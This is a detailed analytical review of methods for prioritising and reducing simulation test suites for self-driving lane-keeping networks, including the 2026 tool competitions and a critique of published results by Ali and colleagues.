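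This example uses three invented roads, K, L and M. K has many bends, but the car drove it smoothly. L is moderately complex, and the car passed with difficulty. M has a simple shape, but the car failed on it. All measurements in the table are already rescaled.

| | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in curvature | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Number of curves | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Section types | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
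| **G** | **0.90** | **0.70** | **0.40** |
| Variation in speed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Variation in steering angle | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Cross-track error | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Variation in yaw rate | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **D** | **0.30** | **0.70** | **0.60** |
| 0.5G + 0.5D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **P** | **0.60** | **0.70** | **0.75** |

The bonus moves M from last place to first. Without it, the order would be L, K, M. A road that has failed before is run ahead of one that has not, unless the rest of the other road's score is more than 0.25 higher.

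The weights can change the order just as much. For a major change of architecture, Ali and colleagues recommend an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.2. K then scores 0.78, L 0.70 and M 0.69, so the order is K, L, M. This calculation keeps the bonus at 0.25, but past failures are also evidence from the old model, so a team that distrusts the old driving features has reason to lower the bonus too. Ali and colleagues suggest a bonus between 0.1 and 0.5.

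The roads in the reduced suite run first, sorted by their score P, followed by the deferred roads, also sorted by P. If M were a deferred road, it would run after K and L even though it has the highest score. The choice of groups and representatives can therefore affect the order more than the score does.

A failed drive usually counts twice, because it earns the bonus and also tends to have a large cross-track error, which increases D. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their signals often overlap. They justify the bonus with experience from ordinary regression testing, where tests that failed before are more likely to fail again. They report an APFD of 0.82 to 0.97 for DAVE-2, and D and H also appear to come from DAVE-2's own drives.

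The bonus does not help find new failures, since those occur only on roads that the old model passed. A team looking for new failures could set H to 0 and rank only those roads. D would then favour roads like L, where the car had trouble but stayed within the limit. The old failures are still worth running separately, to see which ones the new model has fixed.

### Ranking roads with neural networks

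A classifier that predicts failures can also order roads. The program sorts all the roads by their predicted probability of failure instead of comparing each probability with a cut-off. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as failing roads get higher values than passing ones.

ITEP4SDC, by Gullu and colleagues, succeeds their selection tool ITS4SDC. It adds the curvature of each road segment to the length and change of direction that ITS4SDC already used. An LSTM network with 220 memory cells turns each road's sequence of segments into a number between 0 and 1. Lower numbers mean a failure is more likely, so the tool sorts the roads in ascending order.

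EagleSemble uses nearly the same description of the road. Aquilino, Ritacco and Riccio (2026), in *EagleSemble at the ICST 2026 Tool Competition*, calculate curvature by dividing the change of direction, in radians, by the length of the segment, while ITEP4SDC uses the circle through three neighbouring points. For the points (10, 0), (20, 0) and (27, 7), the road turns by 45 degrees and the new segment is 9.9 metres long. The curvature is 0.079 per metre with EagleSemble's formula and 0.077 with ITEP4SDC's. In both tools, the curvature follows almost entirely from the change of direction and the segment length, so it adds little information, but including it saves the network from learning the division.

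EagleSemble replaces the LSTM with transformers. An LSTM passes information along the road one segment at a time, while a transformer compares every segment directly with every other, which could make it easier to connect a bend with a long straight well before it. EagleSemble trains three transformers, two on the raw values and one on rescaled values, and averages the failure probabilities they predict. Averaging should reduce the effect of a mistake by any one of them.

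Aryan and colleagues describe the other three tools in a sentence each:

- RoadFury describes the road with ten values at each step and ranks roads with a transformer. It also averages the network's weights from several stages of training, which often makes predictions more stable.
- RTE4SDC uses a transformer trained in advance specifically for ranking.
- KSERESNET converts the road points into "kinematic derivative features", which presumably describe how quickly direction and curvature change along the road. It ranks roads with a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, and a mechanism that gives more weight to the most useful features.

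All these tools rank roads by predicted failure and ignore simulation time. Gullu and colleagues plan to account for time using the length of the road and how far along it the car is likely to fail. Under a standard rule from scheduling theory, a team that wants to find failures as early as possible would sort roads by failure probability divided by expected simulation time. A road with a failure probability of 0.5 that takes 20 seconds would run before one with a probability of 0.8 that takes 60 seconds, because its chance of failure per second is nearly twice as high.

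### The 2026 competitions

According to the call for entries (*Competition Overview*), teams could compete at either the ICST conference or SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing, and each venue ranked its entrants separately. ITEP4SDC was the only entry at SBFT, and the other four tools competed at ICST.

Prakash and colleagues report that each tool received one suite with its pass or fail results before ordering any roads. After that, it received only an identifier and a list of points for each road. SDC-Prioritizer and Ali and colleagues' score could not have competed as published, because they also need simulation times or driving features.

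The organisers drew roads at random from all of SensoDat to build suites of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 200 roads. They combined these 20 suite sizes with 20 sample sizes, from 10 to 200 suites per sample, which gave 400 samples. In each sample, one suite served for preparation and the tool ordered the rest. At SBFT, this left 41,600 suites to order, which matches the total that Aryan and colleagues report.

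The table shows average results over only the suites for which a tool returned a valid order. Rescaled APFD corrects for SensoDat's 39% road failure rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing road comes before a randomly chosen passing one.

| Tool | Suites ordered | APFD | Rescaled APFD | Time to first fault | Time to last fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 100% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 52 s | 3,273 s |
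| ITEP4SDC | 14.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 55 s | 3,016 s |
| EagleSemble | 14.5% | 0.78 | 0.96 | 46 s | 2,053 s |
| RTE4SDC | 100% | 0.77 | 0.94 | 48 s | 3,804 s |
| KSERESNET | 100% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 78 s | 5,594 s |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 146 s | 5,781 s |

On these suites, the best possible APFD is about 0.81, so RoadFury's order was almost perfect. Each tool took less than a second on average to order a suite.

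Aryan and colleagues point out that RTE4SDC and EagleSemble found their first failure slightly sooner than RoadFury. The random baseline's times imply that an average drive takes about 55 seconds, so all three tools typically found a failure on the first road. A gap of a few seconds could just mean that the first road was shorter, so it is weak evidence that the tools differ.

EagleSemble's short time to last fault is also misleading. RoadFury has a slightly better APFD but took about 60% longer to reach the last failure, which suggests that the suites EagleSemble successfully ordered were smaller. ITEP4SDC's figures are identical in the two competition reports, so the organisers probably reused the SBFT figures at ICST instead of rerunning the tool.

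### Two tools that usually failed to return an order

ITEP4SDC returned a valid order for 5,941 of 41,600 suites, and EagleSemble did so for 521 of 3,600. A total of 3,600 suites is only nine for each of the 400 samples, far fewer than the described procedure would produce, so the ICST evaluation was probably smaller than the one at SBFT.

Aryan and colleagues don't establish why the orders are missing, but the two success rates are so close that the tools may have the same problem. A few unusual roads could be the cause. Suppose a tool can't process 3% of SensoDat's roads, and a single such road makes it fail on the whole suite. A suite of ten roads would have a 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, chance of containing none of them, but for a suite of 200 the chance would be only 0.2%. Averaged over the 20 suite sizes, the success rate would be 14%, almost exactly what both tools achieved. This would also explain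 why EagleSemble's suites seem to have been small.

One possible cause is a road that lists the same point twice in a row. Both tools divide by the distance between points to calculate curvature, and here that distance would be zero. Roads with an unexpected number of points could also cause problems. If the explanation is right, a simple fix would be for the tool to give any road it can't process a default score and still order the others.

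As submitted, though, neither ITEP4SDC nor EagleSemble would be much use to a team. If the team used a random order for every suite where the tool gave no valid one, the average APFD would be about 0.54 for both tools. That is below KSERESNET's 0.62, although KSERESNET looks much weaker in the table.

### Did the tools already know the roads?

As in 2025, the organisers withheld the exact suites from entrants but drew them from SensoDat's public results, so a tool could have been trained on results from the same roads it later had to order.

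Two of the tools were almost certainly tested on roads they had been trained on. Aquilino and colleagues trained EagleSemble on 90% of SensoDat. If they chose that 90% at random, about 90 of the roads in a typical suite of 100 were in its training data. Gullu and colleagues also trained ITEP4SDC on SensoDat, but they don't say how much of it they used.

The training data of RoadFury, RTE4SDC and KSERESNET are less clear. The single suite that tools received for preparation contained at most 200 roads, very few for training a transformer from scratch, and RTE4SDC arrived already trained. SensoDat would have been the obvious source, since it is public and comes from the same simulator, but it is only an inference that these tools used it.

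Aquilino and colleagues' own test has the same problem. They report an APFD of 0.79 on a random subset of 6,675 roads. Only about 3,258 of SensoDat's roads were outside the training data, so if the subset came from SensoDat, EagleSemble must have trained on more than half of it.

This doesn't show that the tools merely memorised results. A network can train on a road without memorising its test result, and ITS4SDC did well on SensoDat in 2025, apparently without having trained on it. But ITS4SDC missed about one failure in five when it selected 37% of the roads, while RoadFury's order a year later was almost free of mistakes. Better networks may explain part of that improvement and roads already seen in training the rest, but the published scores can't separate the two. The top four tools' scores are also too close to rank them with confidence, since the tools may have trained on different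 shares of the test roads.

The organisers could settle the matter by testing the tools on new roads. At about 55 seconds per drive, simulating 1,000 roads would take around 15 hours on one machine. If they generated the roads after the deadline for entries, no tool could have seen them. They should also use new random populations, so that the new roads don't inherit bends from those in SensoDat.

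### The competitions don't include a model change

Both competitions score tools on recorded results from a single driver, BeamNG.AI, and do not compare an old model with its update, although they describe the task as regression testing. The tools learn which roads BeamNG.AI fails and then score higher for putting those same roads first.

A high score of this kind can even be a disadvantage for a team that has just changed its driving model. Suppose the old model is BeamNG.AI and a tool orders all of SensoDat perfectly for it. The 12,654 roads that BeamNG.AI failed would come first. At 22 seconds per road, the average in Ali's measurements, the team would spend about 77 hours on them before reaching a road that could produce a new failure.

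If new failures were spread evenly over the remaining roads, this order's APFD for them would be about 0.31, well below the 0.50 of a random order. The APFD would probably be higher if the network ranked the old model's near misses directly after its failures, but it could not exceed 0.61 even if every new failure came immediately after the old ones. A team that already has the old model's results can avoid this problem by moving the old failures to a separate list.

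## How many failures does the reduced suite miss?

When Ali and colleagues tested their method on DAVE-2, the reduced suites contained about a tenth of the roads and missed 102 of 345 failures, or 30%. Random suites of the same size would have missed about 312. However, the method used recordings of DAVE-2's drives, and the 345 failures seem to come from those same drives. The 30% is therefore weak evidence of how many new failures the method would miss after a model change.

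### The experiment with DAVE-2

Ali and colleagues presented the experiment in March 2026 at SANER, a software engineering conference. They had DAVE-2 drive all 32,580 SensoDat roads in the Udacity simulator. This version of the network controls the throttle as well as the steering, and it was trained to stay in the right-hand lane while driving as fast as possible. They then applied the method to each of the 36 campaigns separately, which gave 36 reduced suites.

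A road failed if the car strayed more than 3 metres from the lane centre. According to Ali, invalid roads also counted as failures, such as a road that starts and ends at the same point, so that the simulator can't place the car. He does not say how many failures were invalid roads. Even a few dozen would matter, because only 1.1% of the roads failed, compared with 39% for BeamNG.AI. Ali warns that Udacity's simplified physics probably makes the car easier to control, which raises the pass rate.

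The published results give the percentage of failures retained in each campaign. Each campaign has so few failures that these percentages convert to whole roads. For example, 45% of 11 failures must be five. Adding up the campaigns gives these totals:

| Generator | Roads | Selected | Failing | Retained | Missed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 12,496 | 2,381 | 131 | 101 | 30 | 77% |
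| Frenetic | 12,135 | 445 | 148 | 89 | 59 | 60% |
| FreneticV | 7,949 | 269 | 66 | 53 | 13 | 80% |
| All | 32,580 | 3,095 | 345 | 243 | 102 | 70% |

The overall reduction is 90.5%, slightly more than the published 89%. More than half of the missed failures are on Frenetic roads, where the reduced suites are very small. The worst result was in Frenetic campaign 6, where the method selected 33 of 944 roads and retained 7 of 16 failures. It retained every failure in three other campaigns. With about ten failures per campaign, one road can change retention by ten percentage points, so the totals are more reliable than the results for any one campaign.

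The paper reports average retention as 79% in its abstract and 73% in its conclusion. The 79% matches the mean of the 13 AmbieGen campaigns. The 73% is the mean of all 35 campaigns with failures, weighted equally. Weighting each failure equally instead gives 70%, which is the figure to use for the chance that the reduced suite contained a given failing road.

### What random selection would have found

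The paper greatly understates how well random selection would do. In AmbieGen campaign 2, the method selected 147 of 973 roads and retained 45% of the failures. Selecting 147 roads at random would retain 15% of the failures on average (147/973), but the paper gives 0.17%.

A random 147 of the 973 roads would contain, on average, 11 × 147/973 = 1.66 of the campaign's 11 failures, or 15%. The printed figure of 0.17% comes from dividing 1.66 by all 973 roads instead of by the 11 failures. Dividing by 973 also reproduces most of the other values in that column.

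Correcting it changes the method's apparent advantage enormously:

| | AmbieGen campaign 2 | Frenetic campaign 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads selected | 147 of 973 | 27 of 928 |
| Failures retained | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Random retention, as printed | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| Random retention, corrected | 15% | 2.9% |
| Advantage, as printed | about 265 times | about 2,900 times |
| Advantage, corrected | 3 times | 20 times |

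The corrected advantage is still unlikely to be luck. Even in campaign 2, which has the lowest retention of the AmbieGen campaigns, a random selection would catch five or more of the 11 failures only about once in 60 tries.

Across all campaigns, the method retained 243 failures, about seven times the roughly 33 that random selection would retain. The ratio is about four for AmbieGen, 16 for Frenetic and 24 for FreneticV. These ratios partly reflect the size of the reduced suites. Retaining every failure would be only about five times better than random selection for AmbieGen, where the method selected 19% of the roads, but 27 times better for Frenetic, where it selected less than 4%.

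### The first ten roads

Ali and colleagues also report the share of each campaign's failures that appeared among the first ten roads in its order. In 24 of the 35 campaigns with failures, this share equals the total retention, so every failure in the reduced suite was among the first ten roads.

Across all campaigns, the first ten roads in each reduced suite contained about 230 of the 243 retained failures. A team could have run just these 350 roads, about 1% of the full suite, and found two thirds of all the failures. Running the other 2,700 or so roads in the reduced suites would have found only about 13 more. In this experiment, nearly all the benefit came from the order, and most of the selected roads added variety but no failures.

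The claim that the method improves early failure detection "by up to 95 times" also comes from the first-ten results. The best result was on FreneticV campaign 5, where the first ten roads contained all seven failures. Ten random roads out of 940 would contain 1.06% of the failures on average, so the method found 94 times as many. This baseline is correct, unlike the one for the whole reduced suite. No method could have scored higher on this campaign, because the ratio cannot exceed the number of roads divided by ten.

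The 95-times figure compares shares of failures within the first ten roads and does not measure time. However, the paper's introduction describes it as how much sooner the first failure appears, and Ali's thesis concludes that failures are found about 95 times faster. The introduction also gives a median improvement of 78 times, but the median of the published results is about 67.

APFD averaged about 0.91 for the whole order. Only 1% of the roads failed, so a perfect order would score above 0.99, which left more room for improvement than in the competitions on SensoDat. A random order averages 0.5, not the 0.2 that the introduction compares with a score of 0.9.

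### Results that contradict each other

Some of the published figures cannot all be right. The reduced suite runs first and contains more than ten roads in every campaign with failures, so the first ten roads can't contain more failures than the suite as a whole. Yet they do in three campaigns:

| Campaign | Failures in the first ten roads | Failures in the whole reduced suite |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic 5 | 75% | 63% |
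| Frenetic 8 | 70% | 60% |
| FreneticV 13 | 87% | 54% |

The last case is also impossible because 87% of the campaign's 13 failing roads is about 11, and only ten roads were selected. In these campaigns, the totals given above for the first ten roads include no more failures than the reduced suites contained.

The APFD values have similar problems. If all seven failures in FreneticV campaign 5 were among the first ten of 940 roads, they would at worst be in positions 4 to 10, and APFD would still be at least 0.99, but the paper gives 0.95. In campaign 6, the score should also be at least 0.99, but the paper gives 0.92.

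The paper reports APFD scores for two AmbieGen campaigns that are higher than the maximum possible. In campaign 15, seven of the 19 failures were outside the reduced suite of 206 roads, so they could not come before position 207. That limits APFD to 0.91, but the paper reports 0.96. It also reports 0.96 for campaign 7, where the limit is 0.94.

Correcting these few errors would hardly affect the totals or change the overall picture. But the errors suggest that the APFD scores were calculated from a different order, or a different set of failures, than the other results. The retention figures are more credible than the APFD scores because they are at least consistent with whole numbers of roads.

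### Choosing roads by shape alone

Ali and colleagues repeated the selection using only the shape of the road sections. The table compares this with the mixed method, which also uses driving features. The chance columns show the average number of selected roads divided by the average campaign size.

| Generator | Shape only: roads | Chance | Retention | Mixed: roads | Chance | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
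| AmbieGen | 170 | 18% | 18% | 185 | 19% | 82% |
| Frenetic | 20 | 2% | 5% | 35 | 4% | 70% |
| FreneticV | 18 | 2% | 3% | 32 | 4% | 65% |

On AmbieGen roads, grouping by shape did no better than choosing roads at random. It did slightly better on Frenetic and FreneticV roads, but the counts are tiny. For Frenetic, 5% of 148 failures is about seven roads, compared with three expected by chance. For FreneticV, 3% of 66 failures is two roads, compared with one or two expected by chance.

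With the corrected baseline, there is little evidence for Ali's claim in the thesis that shape-only selection remains effective and outperforms random selection. This matters because a team with no recorded drives has to select tests by shape alone. Ali and colleagues also recommend giving shape 80% of the weight after a major architecture change, which brings the method close to shape-only selection, which performed no better than chance on AmbieGen roads.

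The mixed method's average retention in the table is 82% for AmbieGen, 70% for Frenetic and 65% for FreneticV, but the results for individual campaigns average 79%, 61% and 82%. FreneticV has the largest gap, and its average number of selected roads also differs, at 27 in one set of results and 32 in the other. The two sets may come from different runs of the method. The mixed method has a large advantage over shape alone whichever set is right.

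### Driving features alone also did badly

Unlike the paper, the thesis includes a comparison in which the program groups road sections only by how DAVE-2 drove them. This retained less than 22% of the failures for all three generators. Ali concludes that shape and driving features complement each other, but it is surprising that combining two methods with such poor results retains 65% to 82% of the failures.

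The way the method picks representatives may explain this. Road sections where the car left or nearly left its lane have similar driving features, such as a large cross-track error and erratic steering. If the method ignores road shape, it may put most of these sections into one group, from which it picks only three, however many failures the group contains. Adding shape would split the group into sharp bends, gentle bends and so on, and each smaller group would supply up to three sections.

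Suppose a campaign has ten failing sections. If all ten are in one group, the reduced suite includes at most three of them as representatives. If shape divides them into five groups of two, the reduced suite includes all ten, because the program keeps every section of a group with three or fewer members. Ali does not test this explanation, but he and his colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could check it by looking at the groups.

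If the explanation is right, the driving features separate failing sections from the others, and shape mainly stops them from ending up in the same group. The method would then depend heavily on the failures being known already.

### Results with Chauffeur

The thesis repeats the experiment with Chauffeur as the driving model under test. Chauffeur failed on 374 roads. The method selected 3,141 roads, including 269 (72%) of those failures, and missed the other 105. It retained 76% of the failures for AmbieGen, 61% for Frenetic and 89% for FreneticV, close to the results for DAVE-2. APFD again averaged about 0.91.

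Selecting by shape alone or by driving features alone again retained far fewer failures, typically 3% to 25% across the two networks. Ali reports that driving features alone worked somewhat better for Chauffeur than for DAVE-2, and attributes this to Chauffeur's memory of recent images, which may make its failures easier to see in how the steering changes over time.

The random baseline for Chauffeur is wrong in a different way. Its values appear to be the expected number of failures among ten random roads, printed with a percent sign. AmbieGen campaign 2, for example, has 16 failures in 973 roads, so ten random roads would contain 0.16 failures on average. The method selected 151 roads from that campaign and retained 44% of the failures. Selecting 151 roads at random would retain 16% on average.

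Because the totals are similar, the method's success is unlikely to be specific to DAVE-2. But the driving features again came from the network being tested, so the second experiment has the same main weakness as the first.

### The same drives supplied the clues and the failures

Ali says in the thesis that the driving features come from running the driving model under test on every road. The team therefore already knows which roads the model failed before the method selects any. Both texts measure success by how many "historically failed roads" the reduced suite contains. Neither describes running DAVE-2 again after the selection to see which roads it fails.

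One of the driving features, the average cross-track error of each section, is almost the same measurement as the failure criterion. A road fails when the cross-track error exceeds 3 metres. If a car drifts steadily from the lane centre to that limit, the section's average is 1.5 metres. If the car stays within 0.3 metres of the centre, the average is at most 0.3 metres. The program can therefore identify the first section as unusual without using the test result.

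The order uses the results even more directly, because it gives a bonus to every road that has failed before. Unless there was another run that neither text mentions, the information used for the order must have come mainly from the drives that contained the failures. Ali had already run DAVE-2 on the same roads for another part of the thesis, with the same 3-metre limit and 545 failures. But that run had no failures in AmbieGen campaign 3 or FreneticV campaign 5, so no road there would have earned a bonus from it. Yet the method put at least seven of the nine later failures in the AmbieGen campaign, and all seven in the FreneticV campaign, among the first ten roads.

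A team with the recorded drives could run only the roads that DAVE-2 failed. That would take 345 roads instead of 3,095 and retain 100% of the failures instead of 70%. Ali and colleagues' method uses the same information but does worse by this measure because it is also meant to cover ordinary driving. A high retention score in this experiment therefore can't show that the method predicts failures.

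In the thesis, Ali acknowledges a possible feedback loop, in which the method favours roads that expose weaknesses already known from the same model. He partly addresses this with an experiment in which one network supplies the driving features and the other supplies the failures.

He also argues that needing a full run is acceptable in regression testing, because a team does it once and then saves time on every later version. This is a reasonable defence of using old recordings, since a team that has just updated its model will usually have the old model's drives. But the experiment used DAVE-2's recordings to find DAVE-2's own failures, while a team needs to use them to find failures in DAVE-2's successor.

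Ranking roads without the failure bonus would have separated some of these effects, but neither text reports such a test. Driving every road twice with the same version of DAVE-2 would also have helped, because the method could then take its driving features from one run and be tested on finding the failures in the other.

### What this means for an updated model

The results show that a reduced suite can contain most of the old model's failures along with a broad range of other roads. This is useful for checking whether an update has fixed known problems. If this check is a priority, the team can add the 102 missing roads on which the old model failed. The reduced suite would then contain every old failure and have 3,197 roads, still less than a tenth of the full suite.

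New failures can occur only on the 32,235 roads that DAVE-2 passed, and the reduced suites contain 2,852 of these, or 8.8%. If new failures were spread evenly over the passed roads, the reduced suites would catch only 8.8% of them. Random selection would catch slightly more, 9.5%, because the reduced suites use some of their places for roads that had already failed. For Frenetic roads alone, the reduced suites would catch about 3% of new failures.

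The overall retention for an updated model then depends on how many of its failures are old ones. Let s be the share of the new model's failures that occur on roads the old model also failed. If the reduced suite catches old failures at the same rate as before, its expected retention is

retention = 0.70 × s + 0.088 × (1 − s)

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the team added the 102 missing roads.

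| Share of failures that are old | Expected retention | With all old failures added |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 75% | 55% | 77% |
| 50% | 40% | 54% |
| 25% | 24% | 32% |
| 0% | 9% | 9% |

These figures may be too pessimistic, because the method tends to keep roads with unusual driving, which probably include some of the old model's near misses. The reduced suite could then retain well over 9% of new failures. The experiment cannot show whether it does, because it never compares an old version of a model with a new one.

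Deng and colleagues came closer to answering this kind of question with their changed versions of Apollo. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) also studies test selection for software updates, using 224 simulated tests of lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Running the full suite takes about 59 hours, so doing it before and after an update would take about five days.

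For lane-keeping on SensoDat's roads, a direct test would need one more full run with a retrained version of DAVE-2. This would take about eight days on one machine. Researchers could then count how many new failures the existing reduced suites contain.

Ali may already have enough data for a rough version of this test. His two runs of DAVE-2 gave different results on many roads. In Frenetic campaign 6, for example, the earlier run had 90 failures and the later one had 16. He could count how many of the earlier run's 545 failures are in the reduced suites without running new simulations. This would show how well the method finds failures that were not in the recordings it used, but not why the two runs differed.

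## Does evidence from the old driving model hold for the new one?

Evidence from the old model holds only in part for the new one, judging by Ali's comparison of DAVE-2 and Chauffeur on the same roads. DAVE-2 had passed about two thirds of the roads that Chauffeur failed, so a list of DAVE-2's failures would have missed most of Chauffeur's. Recordings of how DAVE-2 drove were more useful, and a reduced test suite chosen with them contained 64% of Chauffeur's failures. There seems to be no comparable experiment on successive versions of one lane-keeping network, which is what most development teams work with.

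### Four outcomes for each road

When the old and new versions of a driving model drive the same road, there are four possible outcomes: both pass, both fail, only the old version fails, or only the new version fails. Suppose a full suite has 1,000 roads, each version fails on 20 of them, and a selection method picks 100 roads, including all 20 that the old version failed.

| Old version | New version | Meaning | Full suite | Reduced suite |
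|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No change | 965 | 80 |
| Fail | Fail | The old failure remains | 5 | 5 |
| Fail | Pass | Apparent fix | 15 | 15 |
| Pass | Fail | New failure | 15 | 0 |

The method's retention is 100% when measured on the old version. But the reduced suite contains only 5 of the new version's 20 failures, and none of the roads that only the new version fails. A random 100 roads would have contained 1.5 of those on average. The pass rate is 98% for both versions, so a team that compares only pass rates would see no change.

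*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes counting such transitions for world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop. Its check runs each test under four configurations and flags any test that passes under fewer of them after a revision. A flag is a reason to inspect the test, not proof of a fault. The same is true of a newly failing road, since results can vary between runs of the same model.

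A change from fail to pass also needs care, because the new model might still fail on a slightly sharper version of the same bend. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool for checking this. It generates variations on a known failure, which engineers rerun after an update to see whether the original cause persists, weakens or disappears. This makes good use of old failures, but it doesn't look for new problems.

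### From DAVE-2 to Chauffeur

Ali and colleagues had DAVE-2 and Chauffeur drive SensoDat's roads in the Udacity simulator. They report that the two networks' failures overlapped by 34% on average, with 25% on AmbieGen roads, 52% on Frenetic roads and 21% on FreneticV roads. The overlap appears to be the percentage of roads DAVE-2 failed that Chauffeur also failed, averaged over campaigns. Calculating it this way from the counts in Ali's thesis gives similar averages.

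The counts are also enough to fill in all four outcomes, with DAVE-2 as the old model and Chauffeur as the new one. Five of the 13 AmbieGen rows in the thesis are copies of earlier rows, apparently by mistake. Without them, there are 31 campaigns with 27,771 roads.

| DAVE-2 | Chauffeur | AmbieGen | Frenetic | FreneticV | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 7,555 | 11,898 | 7,832 | 27,285 |
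| Fail | Fail | 24 | 73 | 13 | 110 |
| Fail | Pass | 45 | 78 | 47 | 170 |
| Pass | Fail | 63 | 86 | 57 | 206 |

DAVE-2, the old model, and Chauffeur, the new one, failed 110 of the same roads. If their failures were unrelated, they would share only about three, so a failure by DAVE-2 is a strong clue that Chauffeur may fail too. Chauffeur failed 39% of the roads that DAVE-2 had failed, but only 0.7% of those that DAVE-2 had passed. However, DAVE-2 passed nearly 100 times as many roads as it failed, so most of Chauffeur's failures (206 of 316, or 65%) were on roads that DAVE-2 had passed.

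Some of the published conclusions don't fit these counts. Ali and colleagues write that Chauffeur failed fewer tests than DAVE-2, but in the thesis it failed more. Ali also divides the number of shared failures by the number of roads that at least one network failed, and reports an average of 0.40 and a maximum of 0.83. The same calculation on his table gives an average of 0.22 and a maximum of 0.50.

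He also reports that Chauffeur failed 42% of the roads that DAVE-2 failed on average, while DAVE-2 failed 38% of the roads that Chauffeur failed. He concludes that DAVE-2's failures predict Chauffeur's slightly better than the reverse. But the percentages differ mainly because Chauffeur failed more roads, so the same number of shared failures is a smaller part of its total.

In Frenetic campaign 6, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur each failed on 16 roads, with none in common. Ali suggests that a single confusing image can make DAVE-2 steer wrongly at once, whereas Chauffeur's memory of earlier images reduces the effect of such an image. That memory may make Chauffeur worse on long, gradual bends, where small errors can build up. This explanation for the difference is plausible but untested.

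### How useful DAVE-2's drives were for finding Chauffeur's failures

Ali also selected reduced suites using driving features from one network and counted the other network's failures. This avoids the circularity in his main experiment, where the driving features and the failures came from the same network. The table totals his counts for the 31 campaigns.

| | Suites based on DAVE-2's drives | Suites based on Chauffeur's drives |
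|---|---|---|
| Roads selected | 2,148 (7.7%) | 2,229 (8.0%) |
| DAVE-2's 280 failures | 198 (71%) | 191 (68%) |
| Chauffeur's 316 failures | 203 (64%) | 219 (69%) |

Ali's own averages are higher. He reports that Chauffeur's retention fell from 78.4% to 74.2% when DAVE-2 supplied the driving features, and that DAVE-2's fell from 78.2% to 70.3% when Chauffeur supplied them. In both sets of figures, the loss from using the other network's drives is small.

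Ali doesn't report how many of the 203 Chauffeur failures were new, which is the important number for regression testing, but his counts give a minimum. In AmbieGen campaign 9, the networks had no failures in common and the suite contained all seven of Chauffeur's, so all seven were new. In campaigns with shared failures, the minimum assumes that the suite contained as many of them as possible.

Across all campaigns, the suites contained at least 98 of the 206 new failures, or 48%. Random suites of the same sizes would have contained about 17. Assuming that new failures are spread evenly over the roads the old model passed was therefore much too pessimistic for this pair of networks.

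The most likely explanation is that the suites kept many roads on which DAVE-2 had nearly failed, and that some of these were too hard for Chauffeur.

This is the most encouraging published result for reduced suites, but it rests on a table with known errors. Besides the copied rows, the table's failure counts for DAVE-2 differ from those elsewhere in the thesis for some campaigns. For FreneticV campaign 13, for example, one table lists 7 failures and another lists 13. Chauffeur's recordings also found DAVE-2's failures almost as well as DAVE-2's own recordings did, which is surprising because DAVE-2's recordings include the failures themselves. It would be worth recounting from the raw results before relying on the 48%.

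### The advice to rely on road shape

Ali and colleagues advise giving driving features only 20% of the weight after a major architecture change, and between 0% and 20% when grouping road sections for a suite that will test several models. They reason that a road's shape stays the same whichever model drives it.

Information about a road's shape stays correct after a model change, but that doesn't make it useful for choosing tests. Selecting tests by shape alone was little better than random selection at retaining DAVE-2's failures, and a model change can't make that much worse but doesn't improve it.

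The experiment with swapped driving features, however, suggests that evidence from the old model can still help after a major change of architecture. DAVE-2's driving features helped to retain 64% of Chauffeur's failures, while shape alone retained less than 25% for either network. Ali doesn't report a separate weight for this experiment, so it presumably used the default of 50%. Nobody has published results for the recommended 20%, which might work well or might lose most of the benefit.

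Ali also notes that the suites based on each network's drives were almost the same size, averaging 8.5% and 8.8% of the roads, and takes this as a sign that road shape dominates the grouping. But two suites of equal size can contain different roads. If shape dominated, selecting by shape alone should have worked nearly as well as the mixed method.

A team with recordings from an old camera-based network should probably keep the default weight until it has evidence against doing so. The team has more reason to distrust old recordings if the old model was a different kind of driver, such as BeamNG.AI, or drove at very different speeds.

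Road shape can still help predict failures. In the study by Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues, a classifier using only road features predicted BeamNG.AI's results well. A classifier learns from examples which shapes cause failures, while grouping by shape only identifies similar roads. After a major change, shape is likely to be most useful in a classifier trained on the new model's drives.

### The same roads with another driver and simulator

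The largest published change in results comes from Ali's study of OpenCat, a program he wrote to convert SensoDat's roads for Udacity. OpenCat turns each road into a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through a list of points. The converted points matched the originals almost perfectly. DAVE-2 then passed 98% of the roads, while BeamNG.AI had passed 61% of them in BeamNG.tech.

BeamNG.AI failed 12,654 roads and DAVE-2 failed 545, so at least 12,109 roads changed from fail to pass. Ali gives only totals for each campaign, so anywhere from 0 to 545 of DAVE-2's failures could be new. A team that reran all of BeamNG.AI's failures would have driven 12,654 roads to find at most 545 failures.

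Ali changed the driver, the simulator and the failure limit at the same time, and he acknowledges that his experiment can't separate their effects. Other results give some idea of how much each change matters.

Changing the driver can change the results a great deal, even in the same simulator. In the BeamNG.tech experiments by Birchler and colleagues, Driver.AI failed on fewer than half as many roads as BeamNG.AI did on almost the same suite, probably in part because BeamNG.AI enters some bends too fast.

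The Udacity simulator has simpler physics than the other simulator, which probably makes the car easier to control. It also has plainer graphics, which Ali suggests may suit a camera-based network because there are fewer shadows and reflections to confuse it. No experiment has measured either effect by running the same driver on these roads in both simulators.

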